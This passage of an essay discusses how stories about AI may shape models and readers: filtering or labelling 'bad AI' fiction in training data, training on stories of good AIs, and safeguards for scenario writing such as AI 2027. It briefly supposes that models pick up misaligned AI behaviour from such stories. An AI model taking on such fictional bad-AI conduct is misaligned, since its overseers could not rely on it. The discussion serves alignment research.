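Developers can do more than writers. They can leave stories about bad AI out of the training data, but Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* warns that this works only if they catch about 90% of them. They can instead label such texts so that the model learns to set them apart, or add examples of good AIs. The AI Futures Project had pointed out that, if the worry were right, a million stories about good AIs would solve the problem. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, by one of the people who made that suggestion, admits that it seemed like a joke at the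 time. Aaron Silverbook and a co-founder later offered to produce several thousand such books, and Tice and colleagues used stories from Silverbook's team in some of their experiments. *Special Persona Training* reports mildly positive results from a stranger version, in which a model was trained on half a billion tokens of stories about angelic beings and then told in a prompt that it was one.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

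Labelling a whole work as fiction does little, since general warnings failed to stop readers picking up false facts. Readers did better when they had to look for errors sentence by sentence, so a writer should probably mark each invention where it occurs. Dahlstrom and Ho suggest deciding in advance which parts of a story have to match the real world. In their example, a story can show yeast waiting for its lunch of sugar as long as the temperature and chemistry are right. A novelist writing about AI could invent the people and the company, but add a note wherever a law, incident or technical ability is made up. Nobody seems to have tested such notes, and they would make the story less absorbing.

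Stating a probability helps careful readers, especially if the author gives one figure for the ending and another for the particular path to it. But it may not be enough for everyone. Dahlstrom and Ho cite research in which extreme examples distorted how people saw a risk even though the text also said the risk was low.

There is better evidence for publishing rival futures, since asking people to explain a second plausible outcome reduced their bias in Hirt and Markman's experiments. AI 2027 has two endings, but they share everything up to late 2027, so readers see an alternative to the catastrophe but not to the rapid progress that leads to it. The Centre for Future Generations avoided this by including a future in which progress stalls. Rival scenarios from authors who disagree would be even better, because one team's alternatives tend to share its assumptions.

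Letting opponents check the lines written for them should prevent the crudest caricatures. Kokotajlo says that Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of rapid progress, read a draft of AI 2027 and liked it. Private comments can improve a draft, but readers don't learn from them what the critics still reject. Kokotajlo liked the idea of publishing critiques alongside the next scenario. It is an open question whether this would help readers understand the dispute better, but it would be easy to test.

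Scoring predictions afterwards has worked well in other fields. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and their probabilities are well calibrated. Scenario writers get slower and rarer feedback, and none on extinction. Scores also arrive long after a story has had its effect. AI 2027 graded its first year of predictions ten months after publication, when most early readers had probably moved on. Putting the grades on the same page as the story would at least let later readers see both.
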